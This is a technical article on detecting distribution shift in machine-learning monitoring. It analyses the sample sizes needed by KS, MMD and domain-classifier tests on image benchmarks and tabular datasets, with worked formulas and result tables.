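When δ is 100%, BBSDs' detection rate rises by only two percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 images. By then it detects nearly everything except faint noise, which it misses even when the noise covers every image. When δ is 10%, the rate rises from 54% to 66%. The unaltered images dilute the difference between the two samples in such cases, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which examines images one by one, may work better.

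### Why KS keeps up with MMD

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that KS with Bonferroni did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. Across the six representations they tested with both methods, KS averaged 57% at 1,000 images and MMD averaged 56%.

The correction costs less than it seems to. In large samples, a KS test on one of K numbers rejects when the gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds

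√(−½ ln(α/(2K))) × √((m + n)/(mn))

where m and n are the sample sizes. K appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. With 100 images on each side and α = 5%, a single test needs a gap of 0.19. The ten class probabilities need 0.24, the 32-number codes 0.27, raw MNIST pixels 0.32 and raw CIFAR-10 pixels 0.34. Multiplying the number of tests by 3,072 therefore does not even double the required gap.

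The same formula shows that the correction explains only part of BBSDs' lead. To detect a gap of a given size, tests on raw pixels need 1.7 times as many images as tests on the ten probabilities for MNIST, and twice as many for CIFAR-10. In the benchmark, they needed about ten times as many to reach 47%. Most of the advantage must come from larger gaps, because many of the injected shifts change the classifier's probabilities more than they change any single pixel.

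BBSDs is also the only representation on which the choice of test mattered greatly. With 1,000 images, KS detected 70% of shifts and MMD 50%, using the same ten class probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from how a confident classifier spreads its probabilities. If a shift lowers every image's top probability from 0.999 to 0.99, and the remainder is spread evenly over the other nine classes, each of those nine probabilities rises from about 0.0001 to 0.001. For any given class, about 90% of source images have a probability below 0.0005 and no target image does, so the KS gap is 0.9 and the test can detect the shift from a handful of images.

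MMD is based on distances, which hardly change here. Images of different classes are about 1.4 apart, while the fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 moves an image by only about 0.01. The kernel similarity between the image's old and new positions is 0.9999, so the move has almost no effect on MMD. In effect, MMD mostly compares which classes the classifier chose. Consistent with this, its detection rates at 500 and 1,000 images (47% and 50%) are closer to those of BBSDh (40% and 46%) than to those of KS. The example also shows how KS on BBSDs can detect a shift even when no prediction has changed.

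### From the preprint to the published paper

The 2018 preprint made a stronger claim. Rabanser and colleagues wrote there that, given a suitable low-dimensional representation, KS with Bonferroni outperformed MMD. The published version says only that the two are comparable. The detection rates at 1,000 images, in percent, show where the difference arose:

| Representation | KS, 2018 | KS, 2019 | MMD, 2018 | MMD, 2019 |
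|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 57 | 54 | 18 | 55 |
| PCA | 46 | 54 | 28 | 55 |
| SRP | 53 | 55 | 19 | 54 |
| UAE | 65 | 56 | 59 | 61 |
| TAE | 58 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| BBSDs | 66 | 70 | 48 | 50 |

From the preprint to the published version, MMD improved greatly on raw pixels, PCA and SRP, but hardly at all on the other three representations, probably because the kernel changed. The preprint used exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), whose width is the same for all data, while the published version sets the width from the median distance between images. Under the fixed kernel, two images 10 units apart have a similarity of about 2 × 10⁻²². If nearly all pairs of images are that far apart, their similarities are practically zero and the statistic barely changes when the data shift. In the preprint, MMD on raw pixels never rejected the null hypothesis with 50 images or fewer.

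The preprint suggested that the high dimension of CIFAR-10 caused the failure, but the later results indicate that a badly scaled kernel accounts for much more of it than dimension does. The published text still says that MMD performs poorly without dimensionality reduction. That is true between 20 and 100 images, where raw pixels have the lowest MMD rate of the six representations, but not at 1,000. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the choice of kernel could affect the results, and the two sets of MMD rates suggest that it could determine them.

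Adversarial images also moved from the list of hard shifts to the list of easy ones, because BBSDs with KS detected them in 34% of runs with 1,000 images in the preprint and in 83% in the published version. The paper does not explain the increase, but an attack of different strength would be enough to produce it.

The reviewers mainly objected that the paper compared two-sample tests only with one another and left out other approaches to detecting shift. The area chair encouraged the researchers to add some but accepted the paper as a poster either way. The published results include none, so they show only that BBSDs with KS was the best of 14 related methods. Another reviewer wanted more interpretation of the results, and a third regretted that the experiments covered only images and no streaming data.

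### The original MNIST split is shifted

The tests detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, which were supposed to have none. To find out why, Rabanser and colleagues looked at the images that the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive, and many were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. KS tests on individual pixels, using only the sixes, gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose sixes after seeing the data, which usually makes p-values too small, but this one would remain highly significant after a further correction for ten digits.

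*Spectral smooth tests for goodness-of-fit* (2023) applied a different kernel-based test to the same split and found differences beyond the sixes. It rejected equality overall (p < 0.001). In separate tests of each digit, all but the fours (p = 0.267) and the fives (p = 0.057) differed at the 5% level. Sevens with a crossbar were more typical of the training set.

A difference in who wrote the digits explains this well. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST images back to the handwriting collection they came from. High-school students wrote about half of each set, with 250 students for training and a different 250 for testing. US Census Bureau employees wrote the other half, and in the test set only 48 employees wrote all 4,999 of these images.

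The tests treat every image as an independent draw, even though about 500 of the test sixes come from 48 people who wrote roughly ten each. The two sets of images certainly differ, but it is much less clear whether the difference extends beyond the habits of a few dozen writers, and the tiny p-value exaggerates the evidence that it does. The benchmark shuffled each collection before splitting it, so the difference between the official sets did not affect its other MNIST results.

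SVHN, the house-number collection, was also among the four official splits in the benchmark, but Rabanser and colleagues discuss only the MNIST result. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a mismatch between SVHN's training and test sets too. It compares the distance between two random parts of the training set with the distance between a part of the training set and an equally large part of the test set. If the second distance is clearly larger, the official sets come from different distributions.

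*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examines a standard collection of children's chest X-rays. A classifier trained to separate the official test images from the training pool reached an AUC of 0.697, where AUC is the probability that it ranks a random image from one set above a random image from the other. After the researchers shuffled the set labels, the AUC was 0.503, about chance. The difference between the two sets was strongest among healthy children, and the collection's records lack the information needed to find its cause.

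### Detected but harmless

The MNIST shift does no visible damage, since classifiers trained on the official training set do very well on the official test set. Yadav and Bottou measured an error rate of 0.82% for a small convolutional network. Rabanser and colleagues found a clearer example of a harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographed objects. Their tests correctly found no shift when they shuffled the views, and detected one when they divided the views by angle. The shift in angle did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so retraining the model in response would have gained nothing.

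"Failing Loudly" also proposed a check for whether a shift is harmful, which the preprint had left as an open problem. Once the domain classifier beats chance, developers select the target images that it most confidently identifies as target data. They have these images labeled and measure the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. If it is far below the classifier's accuracy on source data, they treat the shift as harmful. On MNIST, the check classed the medium image shift as harmful and the official split as harmless.

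Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that needing correct labels is a strong assumption, but report that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample approximates the target accuracy well. For 10,000 images, that means 10 to 100 labels. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 random images and more than 9 with 10.

The check also selects the most distinctive images rather than a random sample. If a shift has altered one image in ten, the selected images may all be altered, and the deployed model might fail on most of them while its accuracy on the whole target falls by only a few points. The check also depends on the domain classifier, which detected just 21% of shifts with 100 target images. Two of the three reviewers considered this part too vague or preliminary. One of them also disputed the submission's claim that the domain classifier's accuracy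 gives a worst-case bound on the deployed model's accuracy. If the domain classifier separates source from target almost perfectly, the shift is probably large and the deployed model's accuracy probably low, so high domain classifier accuracy doesn't imply that the deployed model is accurate.

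## Why rare changes need hundreds or thousands of samples

With 1,000 target images, the best pair in the 2019 benchmark still missed 46% of the shifts at δ = 10% and 60% of the knock-outs. This is largely because a test rejects only when the gap between source and target is wide enough, and a rare change can't widen that gap much.

### The gap that a KS test needs

The KS threshold given earlier comes from an approximation. Without a shift, the probability that n target and m source examples show a gap of at least D is close to 2·exp(−2D²·nm/(n + m)). Setting this equal to the Bonferroni level α′ = α/K and solving for D gives the rejection rule:

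D > c · √(1/n + 1/m), where c = √(−½ ln(α′/2))

For the ten class probabilities, α′ is 0.005 and c is 1.73. If both samples have n examples, the threshold falls to D when n = ln(2K/α)/D². The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Numbers tested (K) | c | Gap needed with 100 a side | Examples a side for a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.192 | 369 |
| 10 (class probabilities) | 1.73 | 0.245 | 599 |
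| 32 (compressed codes) | 1.89 | 0.267 | 715 |
| 784 (MNIST pixels) | 2.28 | 0.322 | 1,035 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 values) | 2.42 | 0.342 | 1,172 |

Each extra dimension increases the number of examples needed by less than the one before. At a gap of 0.10, the eleventh dimension adds about ten examples per side, and the 785th adds about an eighth of an example.

The formula approximates the p-value well. *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) shows that for two samples of equal size, it never understates the p-value once each has at least 458 examples. With 100 examples in each sample, it understates the p-value by at most 0.3% of its value. The formula is less useful with 10 in each, where D can only be a multiple of 0.1. The exact probabilities then require a gap of 0.8 for the ten class probabilities and 0.9 for a 32-number code. At 0.9, the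 test on the code raises false alarms in at most 0.7% of runs, well below the 5% allowed, so it misses some shifts that a test using the full 5% would detect.

### When only a fraction of the target changes

Let F be the cumulative distribution of one number in the source, and H its distribution among the altered target images. If a random fraction δ of the target is altered, the target's distribution is

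G = (1 − δ)F + δH, so G − F = δ(H − F)

F and H both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed δ. It reaches δ only if some cut-off separates every altered image from every source image.

At δ = 10%, a test on ten class probabilities therefore needs about 600 images from each of the source and target sets for roughly even odds of detection, even in this ideal case. The odds are only about even because the observed gap varies around 0.10 from sample to sample. About 730 images from each set are enough to detect the shift at least 80% of the time. If the source sample stays at 10,000, about 310 target images give even odds. At δ = 50%, even odds take only 24 images from each set, since the required sample size grows with 1/δ².

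The results of *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a rerun of the benchmark, fit this formula well. As explained earlier, noise on every MNIST image opens a gap of about 0.5 at pixels that are normally black, so noise on a fraction δ of images should open a gap of δ/2. With 784 pixels, the formula gives 41 images in each sample at δ = 100%, 166 at 50% and 4,140 at 10%. In the rerun, the median p-value of KS on raw pixels first fell below 5% at 50, 200 and 10,000 images, which were the next larger sizes tested. The agreement is partly luck, because these medians pool results from MNIST and CIFAR-10 across three strengths of noise.

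The 1/δ² rule applies to the KS test, and other tests can do better. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) studies a target in which a fraction ε of the values has moved upwards. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, the KS test ends up with no power, however far the values have moved. A *tail-run test* counts how many of the largest values in the pooled sample come from the target before the first source value appears, and it can still detect the shift.

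Suppose 10% of the target distribution lies above every source value, and the source and target samples have 100 images each. Without a shift, the probability that the eight highest values all come from the target is 0.003, which is below the Bonferroni level for ten numbers. About 80% of target samples contain at least eight altered images, so the tail-run test usually detects a change that KS would almost always miss. However, a single extreme source image can end the run.

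Huang's main proposal, a two-sample *higher criticism* test, is less fragile. It divides the gap at each point by √(H(1 − H)), where H is now the share of the pooled sample below that point. This gives more weight to gaps in the tails, where chance produces smaller differences. A gap at the 95th percentile of the pooled sample counts 2.3 times as much as the same gap at the median. None of the 14 pairs in the 2019 benchmark used a test of this kind.

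### Predicting the knock-out results

A knock-out changes the class frequencies without altering any images, but the same reasoning applies. With ten equally common classes and a near-perfect classifier, the predicted probability of class 0 is close to 1 for zeros and close to 0 for everything else, so its cumulative distribution shifts by the change in the frequency of zeros. The table gives the number of images needed in each sample for a roughly even chance of detection.

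| Share of class 0 removed | New frequency | Gap | KS, ten class probabilities | KS, MNIST pixels (at least) | Chi-squared, predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.100 | 600 | 1,035 | 85 |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.047 | 2,700 | 4,600 | 560 |
| A tenth | 9.1% | 0.009 | 72,000 | 125,000 | 19,000 |

With 1,000 images in each sample, KS on the class probabilities should detect nearly every complete knock-out and hardly any partial ones, for an average detection rate of about one third across the three fractions removed. With 10,000, it should also detect the removal of half the class, raising the average to about two thirds. Rabanser and colleagues report rates of 0.40 and 0.70, respectively.

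The paper leaves open the size of the source sample, but the KS tests' result at 500 images helps estimate it. With 500 images on both sides, the threshold is 0.109, and the test would miss most complete knock-outs. With 10,000 source images, the threshold is 0.079, and the test would detect nearly all of them, for an average detection rate of one third, which matches the reported 0.33. A large source sample would also raise the predicted rate at 1,000 images to nearly 0.40, so the KS tests probably used most or all of the validation set.

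The table's figures for raw pixels assume that one pixel separates zeros from all other digits, but no pixel does. In the rerun, KS on raw pixels typically detected the removal of all or half of the zeros only at 10,000 images, and it never detected the removal of a tenth.

The chi-squared test on predicted classes (BBSDh) should need far fewer images than the KS test. The KS threshold has to allow for chance gaps in the middle of a distribution, where they are widest, while the chi-squared test scales each difference to the frequency of its class. BBSDh did poorly on average in the 2019 paper, but that average includes many shifts that seldom change the predicted class. The paper's main tables do not give BBSDh's detection rate on knock-outs alone.

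This kind of arithmetic can also reveal mistakes in published results. Kübler and colleagues report that a learned test on class probabilities detected 27% of knock-outs with 10 images a side. But ten images drawn from the unshifted data contain no zeros 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To keep false alarms at 5%, a test can reject at most one in seven samples without zeros, so it can detect at most 14% of complete knock-outs and a smaller share of partial ones.

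The row labels in their table are probably in the wrong order. Five rows are labelled, in order, small, medium and large image shift, adversarial, and knock-out. If the rows instead contain adversarial, knock-out, and small, medium and large image shifts, in that order, the rates at 1,000 images are 83%, 47%, 63%, 80% and 87%. In 2019, BBSDs with KS had rates of 83%, 40%, 70%, 90% and 97% on those shifts.

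### The domain classifier's limit

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of images. If a fraction δ of the target has changed, TV is at most δ. Kübler and colleagues write a domain classifier's accuracy on balanced data as ½ plus half the difference between two shares: the target images it labels "target" and the source images it labels "target". That difference can't exceed TV, so the best possible accuracy is

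½ + TV/2 ≤ ½ + δ/2

At δ = 10%, even a perfect domain classifier is right only 55% of the time. The binomial test requires 9 correct answers out of 10, 61 out of 100 or 532 out of 1,000. To reach these thresholds on average, the classifier needs a total variation distance (TV) between source and target of at least 0.80, 0.22 and 0.064, respectively. If the source and target samples are equal in size, their held-out halves together contain as many images as the target sample. With 10 target images, most shifts at δ = 10% or 50% are therefore too small for even a perfect classifier to reach the threshold on average.

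The binomial test is also too strict for this design. Suppose there are 100 target images, 10% of them altered on average, and the classifier recognises every altered image and labels everything else "source". On 50 held-out images from each sample, it classifies all 50 source images correctly but only about five target images. The test requires 61 correct answers, so the held-out target images would have to include at least 11 altered ones, which happens in about 1% of runs.

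Yet five images labelled "target", all of them from the target sample, are good evidence of a shift. Randomly reassigning the 100 images to source and target would produce that result with probability 0.028. The classifier has at least five altered images to find in 57% of runs, so a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues use, would detect the shift more than half the time. The binomial test treats every answer as a coin flip, but when there is no shift, a classifier that nearly always answers "source" on an evenly divided set will score very close to 50, with much less variation than coin flips would produce.

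KS on the class probabilities also needs a gap of 0.8 to detect a shift with 10 images per side, and 0.245 with 100. The binomial threshold therefore can't explain why the domain classifier detected only 21% of shifts at 100 images when BBSDs with KS detected 47%. Much of that difference probably arises because the domain classifier has to learn what changed using 50 target images. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer images for the test.

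### Imperfect classifiers and kernels

Real classifiers make mistakes, which shrink the gaps. If the best cut-off on the class 0 probability selects 90% of zeros and 5% of other images, every knock-out gap is multiplied by 0.85, and the KS test needs 38% more images. This matters more for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, where classifiers make very few errors.

The KS formula doesn't apply to kernel tests such as MMD, which compare whole images at once and can dilute a shift that is easy to detect with KS. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, MMD typically needed 1,000 images to detect noise even when every image was noisy, while KS on raw pixels needed 50. Faint noise is obvious at a black pixel but barely changes the distance between two images. MMD did better on complete knock-outs, typically detecting them from 500 images, while KS on raw pixels detected them only at 10,000. Removing all the zeros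 changes many pixels slightly, and MMD can pool those small changes.

### Choosing a sample size in advance

Many monitoring systems ignore sample size and compare the difference in category frequencies with a fixed cut-off. A common measure of this difference is the *Population Stability Index* (PSI), Σ(p − q)·ln(p/q), where p and q are a category's frequencies in source and target. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means action is needed. Ba (2026) objects in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the error rates of these cut-offs depend on the sample sizes and the number of categories. When there is no shift, PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the source and target sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories.

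With ten equally common classes and 100 images in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.10 in about 83% of runs without any shift. Removing half of one class gives a true PSI of only 0.033, so a system using the conventional cut-offs would classify this shift as "little change" even with a very large sample.

Developers can use the KS formula to work out in advance what their monitor can detect. If they have 10,000 source images and receive 200 new ones a week, a test on ten class probabilities needs a gap of 0.124 to detect a shift, so it will usually miss a change to one image in ten. Testing two weeks of images together lowers the threshold to 0.088, which is low enough to detect that change if the classifier's outputs separate the altered images almost perfectly.

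## Tabular data from 2021: raw features overtake model outputs

The 2019 benchmark used only images, but most deployed models work on tables of numbers and categories. In 2021, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tried six of the benchmark's 14 pairs on 21 tabular datasets. KS tests on the raw columns needed the fewest rows to detect a shift, followed by the domain classifier and then BBSDs, which had been the best representation on images.

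### Twenty-one datasets and ten shifts

The 21 datasets come from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. They have between 5 and 370 columns, and 15 of them have two classes. The classes are often very unequal in size. In a set of credit-card transactions, for example, only 0.17% of rows belong to the smaller class.

For each dataset, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt set aside 1,000 rows to train a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. They took another 2,000 rows as the source and 2,000 as the target, injected a shift into the target, and compared samples of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rows. They repeated each experiment with five random splits. For PCA and SRP, they kept as many dimensions as PCA needed to retain 80% of the variance.

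Two of the ten injected shifts are label shifts. One, the knock-out, removes 25% or 40% of the largest class, and the other keeps only the smallest class. Two more add small or medium Gaussian noise to half or all of the rows. Two adversarial attacks, ZOO and Boundary, slightly alter a quarter or half of the rows to change the model's prediction.

The remaining four shifts imitate *selection bias*, in which some rows are more likely than others to enter the data. The 2019 benchmark had nothing like them:

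- Joint subsampling mostly keeps rows close to the average row.
- Subsampling drops rows with low values, one column at a time.
- Under-sampling keeps half the rows, choosing those that lie near the smallest class.
- Over-sampling replaces half the rows with new ones interpolated between existing rows.

### Results by shift

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt scored each detector by the smallest sample it needed to detect a shift, ranked the six detectors on each dataset from 1 (best) to 6, and averaged the ranks. The last row of the table gives these averages, and the other rows give detection rates, in percent, for samples of 1,000.

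| Shift | KS, raw columns | Domain classifier | BBSDs | KS, PCA | KS, SRP | BBSDh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | 11 | 0 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Only the smallest class | 55 | 46 | 60 | 36 | 47 | 50 |
| Small noise | 96 | 100 | 74 | 24 | 41 | 4 |
| Medium noise | 98 | 100 | 87 | 49 | 66 | 28 |
| Adversarial (ZOO) | 43 | 42 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 14 |
| Adversarial (Boundary) | 77 | 70 | 72 | 33 | 53 | 47 |
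| Joint subsampling | 20 | 10 | 4 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Subsampling | 71 | 70 | 42 | 66 | 70 | 29 |
| Under-sampling | 100 | 100 | 45 | 100 | 74 | 4 |
| Over-sampling | 100 | 100 | 57 | 100 | 81 | 2 |
| Average rank, all shifts | 2.63 | 2.96 | 3.54 | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.63 |

BBSDs performs best on both label shifts. KS on raw columns and the domain classifier perform best on noise. These two methods and PCA all detect under-sampling and over-sampling on every dataset. PCA is also the best representation for joint subsampling, but it misses most of the small noise.

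For each shift, a Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all six detectors perform equally well. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt then used the Nemenyi test to compare the detectors in pairs. With six detectors and 21 datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 1.65 to be significantly different. On under-sampling, KS on raw columns (average rank 2.43) and BBSDs (4.81) differ by much more than that. On the knock-out, the widest difference is 1.53, between BBSDs and the domain classifier. The lead of BBSDs on label shift agrees with the theory, but it isn't significant over any single detector.

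The knock-out rates are low because, on many of the 21 datasets, the shift is too small to detect with 1,000 rows on each side, even with a perfect classifier. At that sample size, a KS test on two class probabilities needs a gap of 0.066. In MagicTelescope, the larger class makes up 65% of rows, and removing 40% of that class lowers its frequency by 0.12, which a good model's outputs would reveal. In a dataset of Santander bank customers, the larger class makes up 96% of rows, and the same removal lowers its frequency by only 0.025. With ten equally common classes, the frequency falls by 0.0375, about half of what the test needs.

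The rates for "only the smallest class" also reflect small samples. The smallest class makes up at most 47.1% of the rows in any dataset, so a target set of 2,000 rows contains fewer than 1,000 from that class. For the credit-card data, it contains about three. Unless the experimenters repeated rows, the detectors received fewer target rows than the nominal sample size.

### Why the order changed

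A column in a table usually measures something specific, such as age or income, while a single pixel carries little information about an image. If a shift changes people's ages, a KS test on the age column can measure that change directly. Most tables also have far fewer columns than an image has pixels, so the Bonferroni correction reduces the test's power less. With 14 columns and 100 rows in each sample, the KS test needs a gap of 0.25 between the two cumulative distributions to detect a shift, compared with 0.32 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

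The models were also weaker. The 2019 classifiers trained on 40,000 or 50,000 images, while these random forests trained on 1,000 rows and reached an average accuracy of 87%. A decision tree's output stays the same unless a change moves a value across one of the tree's thresholds. In Adult, a census dataset, most people have a capital gain of zero. Slight noise turns those zeros into other numbers, which a KS test on the column easily detects, but a tree that splits on whether the gain exceeds several thousand dollars still gives the same output.

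Much of the reversal, however, comes from the choice of shifts. Without the four kinds of selection bias, the average ranks are close, at 2.72 for KS on raw columns, 2.90 for BBSDs and 2.96 for the domain classifier. Including selection bias makes sense because it is common in practice, for example in web surveys that under-represent people with little internet access. But a benchmark with more label shifts and less selection bias could have put BBSDs first again.

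### How the scoring affects the rates

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values from the five repeats and counted a detection if the average was below the significance level. This is much stricter than testing each repeat separately. If four repeats give a p-value of zero and the fifth gives 0.3, the average is 0.06 and the shift counts as missed. Without any shift, five independent p-values would average less than 0.05 about once in 120,000 times, while a single p-value would fall below 0.05 once in 20. The detection rates are therefore the share of datasets on which a shift was nearly always obvious, and they can't be compared with the 2019 rates, which count single runs.

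They also report an overall accuracy for each sample size, which combines the ten shifts with one unshifted case per dataset. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.09, because it gets only one case in 11 right. With 10 rows, the six detectors score between 0.10 and 0.13, so they detect almost no shifts. With 1,000 rows, KS on raw columns scores 0.69, which means it detects about two thirds of the shifts. This accuracy measure gives little weight to false alarms, since a detector that always raises an alarm would score 0.91, higher than any detector in the study at any sample size.

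### Fitting the significance level to the dataset

With two classes, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. The two probabilities always add up to one, so both KS tests give the same p-value. BBSDs still divides the 5% level by two, so its false-alarm rate is at most 2.5%.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced the Bonferroni correction with a significance level fitted to each dataset. They split the source data at random 100 times, ran the detector on each pair of samples, and took the 5% quantile of the p-values as the level. For the two-class datasets, this level averaged 0.089, compared with 0.025 under Bonferroni.

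The duplicate test explains only the increase from 0.025 to 0.05. The rest probably comes from tied values. A standard random forest has 100 trees, so its class probabilities are mostly multiples of 0.01, and the KS test is conservative when many values are equal. The effect is extreme in three datasets whose smaller class makes up less than 1% of rows, where the model gives nearly every row the same probability and p-values from unshifted data cluster close to 1.

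The fitted level improved the average rank of BBSDs and of KS on raw columns for all ten shifts. It made little difference to the domain classifier, which uses a single test and so needs no Bonferroni correction. With fitted levels, KS on raw columns ranked first of the three detectors on eight shifts, and BBSDs ranked first on the two label shifts.

A hundred splits give only a rough estimate of the 5% quantile, because it depends on roughly the five smallest p-values. Even if the splits were independent, the true false-alarm rate on a given dataset could easily lie anywhere between 1.6% and 10%. *When to Trust a PFN* shows that, for thresholds of this kind set with K calibration runs, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for 100 runs at the 5% level. That bound applies to the average over all the calibration sets an analyst might have drawn, so a particular set could still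 give 10%. It also assumes independent batches of new data, whereas the 100 splits reuse the same source rows. More splits would make the quantile estimate steadier but would not add new rows.

### Combining detectors

Because BBSDs detects label shift better and KS on raw columns detects most other shifts better, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran both and raised an alarm if either rejected at half the usual significance level. With 14 columns, halving the level means that the KS test needs only a 5% larger gap, or 11% more rows, to reject. With a fitted significance level, the combination reached an accuracy of 0.75 with 1,000 rows and 0.83 with 2,000, compared with 0.69 and 0.75 for the best single detector. It detected 34% of knock-outs and 98% of Boundary attacks, more than either detector alone.

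The comparison favours the combination, however, because its significance level was fitted, while the single detectors used the ordinary level. Some of the gain comes from this fitting, which improved the combination's average rank from 3.55 to 1.95 on the knock-out and from 4.29 to 2.26 on small noise.

Adding the model's predictions to the columns that the domain classifier learns from brought no benefit. Accuracy was 0.63, against 0.66 for the ordinary domain classifier, and the method requires training a new classifier for every target sample. Running two separate tests was more accurate and required less computation.

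### A worse model hides more shifts

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt corrupted a growing share of the deployed model's predictions to see how BBSDs depends on that model. The table gives the detection rates (%) of BBSDs with 1,000 rows for three of the shifts.

| Average accuracy of the model | Knock-out | Small noise | Over-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 28 | 82 | 52 |
| 75% | 15 | 76 | 36 |
| 63% | 5 | 70 | 23 |
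| 52% | 13 | 42 | 16 |
| 44% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An accuracy of 40% is about what random guessing would give on these 21 datasets, so it makes sense that BBSDs detects nothing at that level. Noise remains detectable until the model is very poor, while label shift and selection bias become harder to detect much sooner. The rates for the uncorrupted model don't fully match the earlier results. For subsampling, the paper gives 42% in one place and 10% in another without explaining the difference.

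For label shift, the confusion matrix explains the loss. Let p be the list of true class frequencies and C the matrix whose columns give the share of each true class that the model assigns to each predicted class. The predicted class frequencies are then Cp. Label shift leaves C unchanged, so if the true frequencies change by Δp, the predicted ones change by

C · Δp

With two classes, Δp has the form (d, −d), since one class gains what the other loses. If the model misclassifies a share e of the first class and a share f of the second, multiplying Δp by C scales it by 1 − e − f. A model that is 87% accurate on both classes therefore shrinks every label shift by a factor of 0.74. At 75% accuracy the factor is 0.5, and at 63% it is 0.26.

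The number of rows needed grows with the inverse square of that factor, so these three models need about 2, 4 and 15 times as many rows as a perfect one. With more classes, the shrinkage depends on the direction of the shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that the worst case is a change in the true frequencies along the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue. The predicted frequencies may then hardly change, however large the true change is.

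Even a poor model's confusion matrix is usually invertible, so Lipton and colleagues' guarantee for label shift still holds. However, the guarantee can require a larger sample than any monitor will collect.

### Kernel tests on tables

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt left out kernel tests because the 2019 benchmark had found them about as good as combined one-dimensional tests. That finding came from image data, and later experiments on tabular data gave very uneven results.

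*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated daily monitoring of the Adult dataset in batches of 50 to 500 rows. The injected shift moved only the age column, by 5 to 20 years, and was phased in over ten days. KS tests on the columns raised an alarm on up to 90% of the shifted days, and a domain classifier did so on up to 46%. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing.

The units of the columns may explain why MMD failed. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it gives the same result for age in years or in days. But MMD depends on distances between whole rows. Adult contains a census weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no step that rescales the columns. If the columns kept their original units, a 20-year difference in age would have barely affected the distance between two people.

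Other results support this explanation. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) shifted the mean of simulated data with only one column, so no other columns could obscure the change. KS, MMD and classifier-based tests detected it about equally often.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts show no difference. With or without the correction, KS raised an alarm on at most 0.4 of 30 unshifted days on average. Fourteen uncorrected tests should have raised far more alarms, so the software probably applied a correction in both cases.

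Kernel tests do much better when many columns change together. *When to Trust a PFN* includes seven tabular datasets whose source and target differ naturally rather than through injected noise. With batches of 128 rows and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an MMD detector raised an alarm in every run on all seven. A detector based on the model's class probabilities raised an alarm in 70% of runs on average, with rates from 24% on a credit-default dataset to 100% on two others.

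Most of these alarms would have required no action, because on five of the seven datasets the model's accuracy fell by less than five percentage points or rose. MMD flagged all of the harmless shifts, including some that the tests on the model's outputs did not flag.

### When only the relation between columns changes

Every shift that Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt injected changes the distribution of at least some individual columns. Column-wise KS tests can't detect a shift that changes only how the columns relate, such as when the correlation between two standard normal columns changes from +0.5 to −0.5.

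Hinder and colleagues tested this case with simulated streams of 750 rows. The data had two related columns and, by default, three noise columns, and the injected shift reversed the sign of the correlation. In another dataset, the shift rotated two overlapping squares by 90 degrees. Over 500 runs of each setting, kernel tests separated shifted from unshifted windows more reliably than column-wise KS, which did little better than chance.

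A domain classifier built from a random forest also did poorly. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, so when only the correlation has changed, no first split separates source from target, and the tree has to make an unhelpful split before a second one can succeed. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares whole rows, was the best domain classifier on the correlation data but the worst on a dataset where the values moved along a diagonal. A domain classifier's performance therefore depends on how well its model suits the shift.

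The two best detectors in the 2021 study were column-wise KS tests and a random-forest domain classifier, both of which perform poorly here. They might not rank highest on a benchmark that included changes in correlation.

A suitable representation can solve the problem for KS. In the example above, the sum of the two columns has a standard deviation of 1.73 before the shift and 1 after it, which produces a KS gap of 0.13. With about 220 rows on each side, KS would detect the shift roughly half the time. But the analyst has to test the right combination, and a random one may include many columns that haven't changed. Adding noise columns made all the detectors that Hinder and colleagues tried, including the kernel tests, perform much worse.

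### Labels inside the test: the stream experiments

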